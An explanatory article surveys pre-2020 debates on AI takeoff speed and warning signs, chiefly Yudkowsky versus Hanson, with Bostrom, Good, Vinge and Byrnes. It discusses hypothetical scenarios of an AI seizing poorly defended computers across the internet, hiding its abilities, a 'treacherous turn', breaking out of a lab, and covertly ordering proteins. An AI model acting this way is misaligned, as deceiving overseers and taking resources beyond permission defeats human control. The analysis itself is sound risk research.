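# Takeoff speed and advance warning in AI risk debates before 2020

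## Takeoff and the kinds of warning people hoped for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Between 2008 and 2020, a small group of writers argued, mostly on blogs, about what would happen once somebody built it. They used "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In a sudden takeoff (also "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" or "foom"), a far stronger system appears before weaker ones have changed the world much. In a gradual takeoff (also "slow" or "continuous"), slightly weaker systems have already transformed the world by the time the far stronger one appears.

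Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that takeoff would be sudden. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against this view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued that takeoff would be gradual but still quite short. The speed of takeoff mattered to them because a powerful AI with the wrong goals might do irreversible harm, and the world would be better prepared if it had warning.

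People meant several different things by "speed" and by "warning", so knowing whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual was not enough to tell how much warning there would be.

### What "speed" measures

The best-known classification, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), sorts takeoffs by how long a machine takes to go from roughly human level to vastly exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff gives governments time to respond and engineers time to test each somewhat stronger system before building the next. In a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on preparations people made beforehand.

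Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one, and reasoned from a simple ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, first because success attracts money and later because the AI would pass "crossover", the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance might fall, since a project could buy much more hardware or let a human-level machine read the whole internet.

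The ratio is true by definition, so the forecast depends entirely on guesses about its two terms. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, did not think the argument held. She thought its most controversial step was the claim that progress before crossover would already be explosive, or else that crossover was close. She used Google to show that a feedback loop can be too small to call an explosion, with crossover still far off. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast.

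Bostrom also starts measuring takeoff when AI reaches human level, which is rather late for judging how much warning people would get. Two six-month takeoffs both count as "moderate" in his scheme, even if AI had spent ten years remaking the economy before reaching human level in one and had been a laboratory curiosity until the month before in the other. People would have a decade of notice in the first case and almost none in the second.

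*More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* (2020), a forum post, distinguishes three things that people had been calling speed: whether progress jumps off its earlier trend, how steep it is, and how much calendar time it takes. If a measure of AI ability has doubled every two years, and one new system then scores eight times as high as the last, that single step equals three doublings, or six years of earlier progress. Writers in this debate called such a jump a discontinuity, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, measured its size in years of past progress. If the measure instead starts doubling every two months, with each new system only slightly ahead of the last, progress is very steep but has no discontinuity. Calendar time depends on distance as well as steepness, so steep progress can still take years to reach a dangerous level if that level is far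 enough away.

The speed of takeoff is easily confused with whether one project gets far ahead of the rest. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) points out that readers who classed Hanson as "slow" had misread him. He thought machine intelligence might make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he denied that one project would leave all the others behind.

According to *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, a jump in progress might itself alert people to the danger, though perhaps too late to help. Rapid progress without a jump might also alert them, since the world would visibly start to go crazy. But if progress were smooth and slow over many years, people could miss the danger altogether because they would get used to each change as it came. Once people have noticed, whether they can react in time depends on how many months or years remain, although AIs just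 short of AGI might help them do a great deal of research in a few months. This is armchair reasoning with no data behind it, but it is enough to show that people would not necessarily be more likely to notice a slower takeoff.

### Four kinds of warning

A warning helps only if it comes early enough for people to act on it and enough of them believe it. Writers in this debate hoped for at least four different kinds of warning.

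One kind of warning was a forecast of when AGI would arrive. In surveys, many AI researchers said human-level AI would take 40 or 50 years. A forecast can come decades ahead, which isn't assured with any other kind of warning, but it is hard to know how much to trust it. Hanson complained about this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He recalled that researchers in one survey expected it to take about twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to be able to do nearly everything. Hanson said that if machines can do everything more cheaply, then they will, so at least one of the two answers looks wrong.

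A visible gain in capability is a more solid kind of warning. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Nobody disputed the result, but people disagreed about what it was a sign of. Hanson granted that AlphaGo was a real lump in the record of progress, but he thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He also noted that every earlier AI boom had come with impressive demonstrations. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed naming the telling milestones in advance and watching for them, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the objection that this plan works only if ample time remains between the milestones and AGI.

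People also hoped to see an AI misbehave while it was still weak enough to stop. An alarming or harmful incident that falls short of catastrophe is usually called a warning shot. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the standard example of an AI that tries to break out of a lab. Unlike AlphaGo, which was evidence only of skill, such an incident would be evidence of danger. But the AI would have to misbehave early, and Bostrom worried about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while weak and acts against people once it is strong.

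The last kind of warning people hoped for was a signal that everyone would accept. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, compared such a signal to a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people who sit still in a smoky room will get up when it rings because they no longer fear looking foolish. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as a fire alarm for AI if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Various people had proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as such thresholds. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* recounts that machines passed all three, and people still did not generally believe that AGI was imminent.

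Takeoff speed affects these four kinds of warning very unevenly. A sudden takeoff removes most of the intermediate gains in capability, more or less by definition. It affects forecasts much less, since people can make them, well or badly, however capability grows. Whether a weak AI would misbehave openly depends on its motives and cunning, and whether a signal would be generally accepted depends on people.

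### Start early or wait

The practical question behind this debate was whether people should work on AI safety now or wait until the problem was clearer. Hanson favored waiting by default, telling AI Impacts that people would know more later and that money saved now would buy more work then. He thought it made sense to wait on most problems until they "show themselves in a substantial form", and that anyone who wanted to start sooner on AI safety must argue that it was an exception.

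He agreed that a sudden takeoff would be one. If AGI appears at a single time and place, fully formed and past influencing, people can affect it only beforehand, and since they don't know the date, they have to begin at once. Hanson gave the example of AGI arriving all in one lump, at an unpredictable moment, after an average wait of two centuries. The chance that it arrives next year is then 1 in 200, which is high for something that could end everything. If it arrives instead as the sum of many small advances, a two-century average means that it will take roughly two centuries, and next year is safe. Because he thought the lump improbable, Hanson (2017) concluded in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that work on AI risk was worth much less at present than its supporters believed, and he asked why people should not "mostly wait" and deal with problems as they came up.

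Yudkowsky disputed the premise that nobody could yet do anything useful, and listed three existing research agendas. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his prediction that people who planned to wait would at best act too late to help much, and on average would not act until the matter was essentially over. Wei Dai, another writer on these forums, replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with reasons that did not depend on foom.

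So the case for early work never rested on sudden takeoff alone. Even if takeoff is gradual, waiting makes sense only if the warning signs are specific enough for researchers to know what to fix, and if people respond to them. A bare forecast would not be enough. Hanson expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and he expected institutions to deal with it much as they deal with unruly firms and governments now.

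### Two precursors: Good and Vinge

The idea of runaway machine improvement is much older than the blogs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Later writers spent decades on this condition, which Good covered in half a sentence.

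Good's definition doesn't specify how long the explosion would take, and readers have assumed very different durations. He thought a machine of ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, since it is cheaper to make human brains in the usual way, but that if someone could build one, a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. On that estimate, there would hardly be a human-level stage, and so little time to take stock. Before then, Good expected close teams of people and computers to do the best intellectual work, and he guessed that by about 1980 their feats would attract large grants. He also held it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He was right to bet on very large artificial neural networks that learn by reinforcement but wrong about the date, which suggests that a forecast can identify the right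 method and still be a poor warning of when to expect the result.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed symptoms that people could watch for as the Singularity approached. By "the Singularity" he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster. He thought this already took about eighteen months rather than decades, though he allowed that his own aging might explain the impression. He also described signs that the Singularity was not happening, chiefly that improvement in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or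 after 2030.

Vinge listed symptoms of an approaching singularity, gave a range of dates for it, and predicted that the idea would become commonplace. But he thought the event "may still be a great surprise", perhaps even to the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." He thought the human era might then have a month or two left, or a day or two.

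Vinge also did not think that believing in the threat would be enough to stop progress. Every government on Earth could understand the threat and be in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, and progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding it only lets someone else get there first. Even an early warning that everyone believed would therefore not be usable. Vinge had no evidence for this beyond his view of how rivals behave, but the problem he raised does not depend on the shape of the takeoff curve.

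### The main texts, 2008 to April 2020

- November 2008: Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?" opens the debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.
- 2013: MIRI publishes the whole exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), together with Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".
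- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings the subject to a wide readership.
- August 2017: Hanson argues that only foom would justify much work on AI risk now.
- October 2017: Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no fire alarm.
- February 2018: Christiano publishes "Takeoff speeds", and AI Impacts publishes a review of the arguments for a discontinuity around AGI.
- November 2019: AI Impacts publishes its interview with Hanson.
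- April 2020: AI Impacts reports the results of its search for discontinuities in the history of technology.

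## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local takeoff

Yudkowsky made most of his case in blog posts in November and December 2008, many of them replies to Hanson. He expected an AI to become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours, and then to make technological advances that would take people decades. He also expected this to happen inside one project. He wrote that most people who disagreed with him objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local.

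Yudkowsky listed several ways steady effort can produce a sudden jump, and argued that only some of them had to apply to AI for its progress to jump suddenly too.

### Cascades, insights and cycles

In a cascade, one development makes the next possible. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives the example of farming. Farmers stayed in one place and traded the same goods repeatedly, so they began to keep records of debts, which led to writing. Their surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their lives on a single subject. History sped up enormously, although human brains had not improved. Yudkowsky thought that human intelligence had itself evolved through a cascade, and he admitted that it is very hard to predict which developments will start one.

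Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Calculus, for instance, is useful far beyond the problem of gravity. Programmers with an insight into intelligence might pull well ahead of programmers without it, and an AI might jump ahead once it could work out such insights for itself.

A cycle is a process whose output becomes its own input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. The average number of further fissions each fission causes is called k. A chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated in advance that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers.

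The team put layer 57 in place with control rods holding the reaction down, then pulled the last rod out in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and leveled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, until he shut the pile down. The value of k was only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the count would have leveled off again.

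The pile shows that a very small change in one number can abruptly change how a regular process behaves. It doesn't show that AI has such a number, or where the threshold lies. One reader commented that Hanson would have no reason to dispute the story, and that Fermi had succeeded because he had a precise model, while Yudkowsky had offered none.

### Feeding intelligence back into its own design

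The central step in Yudkowsky's argument is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI. In his account of history so far, natural selection produced human brains, people used their brains to develop methods such as science, and they used those methods to learn how to build bridges and computers. But nobody could use a computer to redesign the human brain, so people went on inventing things with much the same brains as before.

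Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve the algorithms it thinks with, and so get better at making further improvements. For example, its programmers might give it the ordinary task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI relies on such an algorithm itself, it could install the improved version and start the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared the change to an investor who stops spending the interest on a bond and begins reinvesting it. Human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same, so he saw no reason to expect the same curve once the researchers themselves were improving.

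Yudkowsky did not think that feedback always leads to an explosion. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), he imagines running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on itself. If it becomes 20% faster and uses the extra time to find more speedups, the total gain is 24% after the next round, then 24.8%, and it never passes 25%. Each round yields a fifth of the gain from the round before, so k is effectively 0.2.

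EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to recursive self-improvement. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed its lack of insight. In a comment on his *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he said that most AIs would not take off and that a self-improving process could stay stuck for a billion years.

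Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, with little chance of anything in between. He argued that a takeoff at a pace comfortable for people would require the returns on self-improvement to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called a "keyhole."

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes how an AI's self-improvement might go from very slow to runaway. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already identified, so it looks stalled to an observer. Then it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great many. It is no smarter at first, but each improvement now runs on far more hardware and is more likely to lead to another. He compared this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. Human ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold,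 while an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people already had much faster computers than they knew how to use well. A processor of the time ran at two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second, so the right software might produce high-quality thought too fast for any person to follow. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, or, as he put it, could rewrite the field's standard textbook.

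Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on any of this because the feedback would amplify small irregularities. One reader asked how he could then be so sure that a gentle takeoff was unlikely. He answered that astronomers can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing its exact path. He thought the human timescale was a similarly small target.

Whether the range of middle speeds is small depends on how one measures it. A century is nearly a million times as long as an hour, and if each tenfold step between them counts equally, takeoffs lasting from one month to thirty years fill more than two-fifths of that span. The same reader also pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI and build its parts for some time afterward, which would tie its progress to the human pace at the start. Yudkowsky gives stronger reasons for expecting acceleration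 than for thinking that the middle speeds are rare.

### Why one project could do it alone

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect many specialized AIs that would trade skills and improve together as an economy, with no single AI able to do everything. In their collected debate, Yudkowsky gave two main reasons to doubt this.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like skill in only one field, such as biology research. Such work draws on long-range planning, abstraction and the ability to form new hypotheses, and a system with those abilities could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with a single human-like skill to an economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

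He also thought AIs would have difficulty sharing what they learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time may each form a concept of it, but they store it differently, and neither can copy the other's. Even two copies of the same program would need a special shared language, and programs with different designs would need much more. Yudkowsky observed that programmers in 2008 could download data for a new AI but could rarely buy ready-made learning to plug into it. Changes to an AI's code would be similarly hard to sell, so the gains from self-improvement would mostly stay where they were made.

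Yudkowsky based this on the practice of the time and said that anyone who expected that practice to change needed to argue why it would. It has since changed, and developers now routinely start from neural networks trained by others. That weakens this part of his argument, although a project can still keep its best network to itself.

Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs did learn to share improvements, people would fall behind a whole economy of AIs much as they would fall behind a single one. Human brains can't install the improvements, so people would be like a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt any of the new technology. Whether a takeoff is local matters a great deal to who would control the future, but less to whether unaided people could keep up.

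### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute in more economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can invest its thinking in better algorithms, faster processors or more hardware, each of which can give it more thinking to invest. He sketched three answers to the question of how large these returns are and whether they last as the AI keeps reinvesting them.

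- In an "intelligence fizzle," k is below 1. Each further gain costs exponentially more computing, so reinvestment hardly helps. If 1,000 units of work yield about 6.9 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding those 6.9 units to the work raises the yield by less than 0.01. Life goes on mostly as before.
- In an "intelligence combustion," k is slightly above 1. The world economy already behaves this way, and AIs gradually make it grow faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. The upheaval would be unprecedented but would leave people "some chance to react."
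- In an "intelligence explosion," k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly. It rewrites its software or acquires more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it can design new proteins, order them from laboratories by email, and use them to build better machinery.

Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile again to explain why the waiting time between investments matters as much as the size of the return. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them k was 0.9946, below the 1 needed for growth, so the reaction could grow no faster than the late neutrons allowed. Had k been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. Similarly, an AI that must wait for new factories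 may get excellent returns and still grow slowly.

Yudkowsky said he did not mean the nuclear pile as an argument by analogy. He noted that uranium doesn't try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals may look for a way around an obstacle. He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as curves and check which curves were inconsistent with the history of evolution, computing and science. Asking which curves fit was better than asking whether AI resembles a reactor, because evidence could in principle help answer the question. But he had no measured returns for a self-improving AI, and he said people probably couldn't find out the date of an intelligence explosion.

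### What people would see beforehand

The 2008 posts contain little about warning signs, but Yudkowsky concluded, "You can't count on warning, or time to react." This is weaker than claiming that no warning will come.

Yudkowsky's list of possible paths allows for a lot of visible progress before takeoff. In the path he feared most, programmers with little understanding build a fast but rather stupid mind, which improves itself to the level of a very clever human and then takes off. Hardly anyone would have seen a human-level AI before that. In another path, researchers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability before it can improve itself, so people could watch AI improve for years and still be surprised by the last step. Yudkowsky thought this path less likely and said it would count somewhat against him, but he did not rule it out.

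The reactor shows what kind of sign would help. Fermi knew the neutron count would not level off again because he understood what was happening inside the pile. Anyone who only extrapolated from the count would have expected it to level off, as it had every time before. Someone with Fermi's theory could also learn from the levels themselves. In a simple chain reaction, a steady supply of neutrons is multiplied by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If AI self-improvement worked like this, researchers could measure how much of each gain carried over into the next and see the threshold approaching.

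Yudkowsky had reasons to expect AI self-improvement to be less orderly than Fermi's nuclear chain reaction. An AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so one round of gains may be a poor guide to the next, and a sudden supply of hardware could carry it past the threshold in one step. Researchers also understood thinking less well than Fermi understood uranium. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested that Yudkowsky's account still left room for warning. If the explosion has to wait until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of notice while it acquires the necessary skills. Another commenter replied that even a six-month takeoff might leave no time, because the AI could hide until it was ready to act.

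Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could build the equipment it needed without anyone noticing. Hanson suggested that it would struggle to, since factories are large and spread out. Yudkowsky thought it could invent cover stories and order proteins without raising alarm. Hanson found this an extreme amount to assume of a "week-old box" that had made no other mark on the world. By this point, their disagreement about warning was as much about how well an AI could deceive people as about how fast it improved.

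Yudkowsky concluded that builders had to get the first superintelligence right on the first attempt, because one serious mistake might be fatal. He thought it would need "careful crafting" by people who understood intelligence well enough to check each change the AI made to itself, and who would hold back improvements they could not yet verify. The research therefore had to be finished in advance, and Hanson agreed that this would be true if takeoff were sudden.

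### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) recounts that the program learned without any human games, used four of Google's specialized chips, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler and stronger than all the earlier versions.

In an essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program had not needed the skill at Go that humans had accumulated over centuries. He argued that, on Hanson's view, a lab should need many components from a broad market, which would keep any one lab from getting far ahead. DeepMind had instead used a simple design, its own expertise and chips that outsiders could not easily obtain. Yudkowsky also stressed the speed of the gain, although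 most of his argument in 2008 had concerned self-improvement.

In a reply linked from MIRI's November newsletter (MIRI, 2017), Hanson argued that AlphaGo Zero is powerful but narrow. Learning whether a powerful and broad system must be complex requires looking at systems that are both powerful and broad, and the human brain is arguably the only one available. One capable program that relies mainly on one simple tool is little evidence either way.

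Hanson was right about the limits of the evidence. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice, which isn't possible in biology or politics. AlphaGo Zero also improved its play without redesigning its learning method, so it was not a small-scale example of recursive self-improvement. But its success was evidence that one lab can get far ahead with a simple system, at least in a narrow field. It also showed that a system can go from novice to superhuman too quickly for anyone outside the lab to react, even after years of visible research.

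Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the position he had defended against Hanson implied. He kept his strong prediction for AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but said he was less sure about lower levels. This revised view allows for much more visible progress before the intelligence explosion than the nightmare path of 2008.

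### A new kind of AI with few forerunners

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes put forward a current version of this view in his 2025 "Foom and Doom" posts. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, which a small group might develop with little computing power and almost no warning to anyone else. He estimates that the transition to superintelligence would take zero to two years. The resulting system could learn whatever it still needed to know far faster than people can. Byrnes imagines it starting with no knowledge of cryptocurrency and surpassing the world's experts after a day of reading and trying out code.

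If he is right, people could follow today's AI closely and still be unprepared, since the dangerous kind might attract little attention until very late. He therefore wants researchers to work on safety methods, testing procedures and a general plan now, before the new kind of AI looks like an obvious route to AGI. One reader worried that such a forecast would encourage well-meaning groups to try to build this AI first. Byrnes considers inventing it part of the problem, even when safety researchers do it.

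Byrnes also imagines an AI doing the equivalent of all the world's research, with hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments running at once. The same reader doubted that the work could stay hidden, because people would surely notice a project hiring that much equipment. The reader also thought that even reaching human level would be expensive, because a learner has to test its ideas against the world, and few subjects are like chess, where a program can learn by playing itself.

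How much warning this would give depends on when the heavy spending begins. If an AI needs vast resources to reach human level, people could notice the spending while the AI is still weak. If it needs them only afterward, it may already be too capable to stop by the time anyone notices the purchases. People would also have to recognize what the spending was for, which is harder when many companies are buying large amounts of computing power for ordinary AI.

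## Hanson's case for gradual, shared progress and for waiting

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement, he wrote in the exchange they later published, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

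### Jumps in economic growth

Hanson started from the history of growth, in which he saw long periods of steady growth broken by rare shifts to much faster growth. He counted perhaps four such shifts: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Judging by their spacing, he thought another might already be due. He expected it to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month.

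An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so the progress Hanson describes is "gradual" only in the sense that no single project takes most of the gains.

Hanson's history of growth is also less reassuring about warning than his later writing. He wrote that the earlier growth modes had appeared "with little warning". If the pattern held, the next one would also come with little notice, however widely people shared in it.

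Yudkowsky objected that such a trend need not hold once something other than human brains was doing the research. Hanson conceded a good deal, putting the probability that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Four events could hardly support more confidence, and most of his case rested on how innovation works inside an economy.

### Many small insights, and rivals who copy

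Hanson's opening post described an imaginary company, UberTool, that pitches a plan to investors. The company would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and continue until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right idea years before nearly everyone else, but this did not enable it to take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward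 in time to see modern software would have saved him, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the team's inventions did too little to improve the team itself. A mouse helps an engineer work a little faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Engelbart's story is good evidence that a head start in tools does not give a team control of an industry, but much weaker evidence about an AI that can rewrite itself.

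Hanson then asked what makes the best competitor in any market, including one for minds, much better than the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It narrows when firms buy parts from one another, since the winner's gains then also go to its suppliers, and when rivals can find out what the leader is doing and copy it. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

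Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He also pointed out that an AI that had taken over computers across the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Neither had a way to weigh the factors against each other.

Neither of them dwelt on how copying affects advance warning. If rivals can match a leading system within months, anyone who studies the second-best system has a fair idea of what the best one can do. Otherwise, the leading developer may be the only one who knows what its system can do.

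### Lumpiness

Hanson came to describe much of this in terms of "lumpiness", the share of progress that comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If AI research is very lumpy, a team that makes one large advance may jump far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson told AI Impacts that citations were one of the most concrete measures available. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a relatively small fraction of the total. Most fields also follow the same curve when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. He also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps made up a small part of the overall improvement. He said big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths out progress.

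In 2018 Hanson proposed checking whether citations in machine learning had become unusually unequal, and he expected that they had not. But he noticed that researchers might cite a paper according to its rank in its field, regardless of how large an advance it was. Citations would then be distributed the same way in every field, even if the sizes of advances were not. He thought researchers were unlikely to cite this way, but the uniform distribution he was relying on can't rule it out.

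One reader raised a different difficulty, using the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the many small improvements leading up to it increased the size of the largest nuclear explosion anyone could set off, until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. A system's ability can therefore jump even when its parts improve smoothly. Hanson had allowed for something like this in 2017, when he wrote that a system might cross a large natural threshold, but we can't tell from citation counts whether AI has one.

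*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses a proposal by Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed that powerful AI would come as many separate services, each with a narrow job, such as interpreting requests or testing other systems. Hanson called this a claim about lumpiness of tasks, meaning how many jobs a single system has to do to be efficient, whereas his own argument had been about lumpiness of innovation.

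In this post, Hanson drew his evidence from the size of firms. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a handful of giant monopolies, but most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for, and to buy it from someone else otherwise. Hanson expected similar pressures to keep AI services separate, and complained that people worried about AI treated the history of business and software as largely irrelevant.

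Drexler's critics thought AI might be an exception. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that separate services would probably come first, but expected that a single system that learned tasks end to end would outperform them, as had already happened in computer vision and language. Peter McCluskey imagined people using AI services to cure cancer and checking each subtask. The checks might delay the cure by hours or months, and he worried that the delay would tempt someone to use a unified agent instead.

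Shah has so far been closer to the truth about how many tasks one system can do. Companies now sell single models that translate, write software and answer medical questions. But several companies sell models of broadly similar ability, and none has left the rest far behind, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

### From gradual progress to waiting

In his 2017 post on foom, Hanson compared AIs to organizations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and arguably smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly under control. Outsiders rarely need to study how a firm manages its own staff, because the firm has good reason to study this itself. He asked why the same methods should not work for AI.

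He agreed that they might not work if one small team could become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or innovating. But he stressed how much a person had to believe to expect this. It was not enough to think that machines would become far smarter than people, that they would do so soon, or that a world full of them would grow much faster.

Hanson argued that the date of AGI's arrival is easier to predict if AGI comes from many small advances than if it comes in one lump, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose AGI needs 100 steps, one after another, and each takes an unpredictable time that averages two years. The expected total is 200 years. Fast and slow steps largely cancel out, so the typical error is only about 20 years, or 10% of the total. If AGI instead needs a single step that takes 200 years on average, the typical error is about 200 years. Hanson's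 own rough estimate of the error in the case without lumps was also 10% either way.

But this helps only if somebody knows roughly how many steps remain. Hanson granted that the date would still seem fairly random to people who had no idea how close they were. But he thought people did have some idea, because researchers with long, broad experience of AI said pretty uniformly that they were not close.

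Hanson's distrust of impressive demonstrations came partly from experience. He told The Blaze, an American media company, that in 1983 he had read about dramatic new AI demos, decided that machines must be nearing human level, and left graduate school in physics for nine years of AI research. He said he had been quite wrong, and that AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150.

Asya Bergal, who interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, attributed much of his disagreement with people worried about AI to these long timelines (*Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, 2019). His answers support her reading. Even someone who expected perfectly smooth progress would have little reason to wait if they thought AGI was fifteen years away.

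His best-known analogy also depends on how distant the problem is. He told AI Impacts to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He said they could have done nothing useful, and founding an academic field for the purpose would have been silly. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) used cars and international courts to argue similarly that people usually work out how to control a thing once they have examples of it, because the methods depend on the details. So he expected useful safety work to begin with concrete designs, and he doubted that anything large had to be coordinated before concrete signs of trouble appeared.

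But a thousand years is an extreme case, and Hanson himself said that the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it. If a field takes twenty years to build, people should start at least twenty years before they need it, even without a concrete design.

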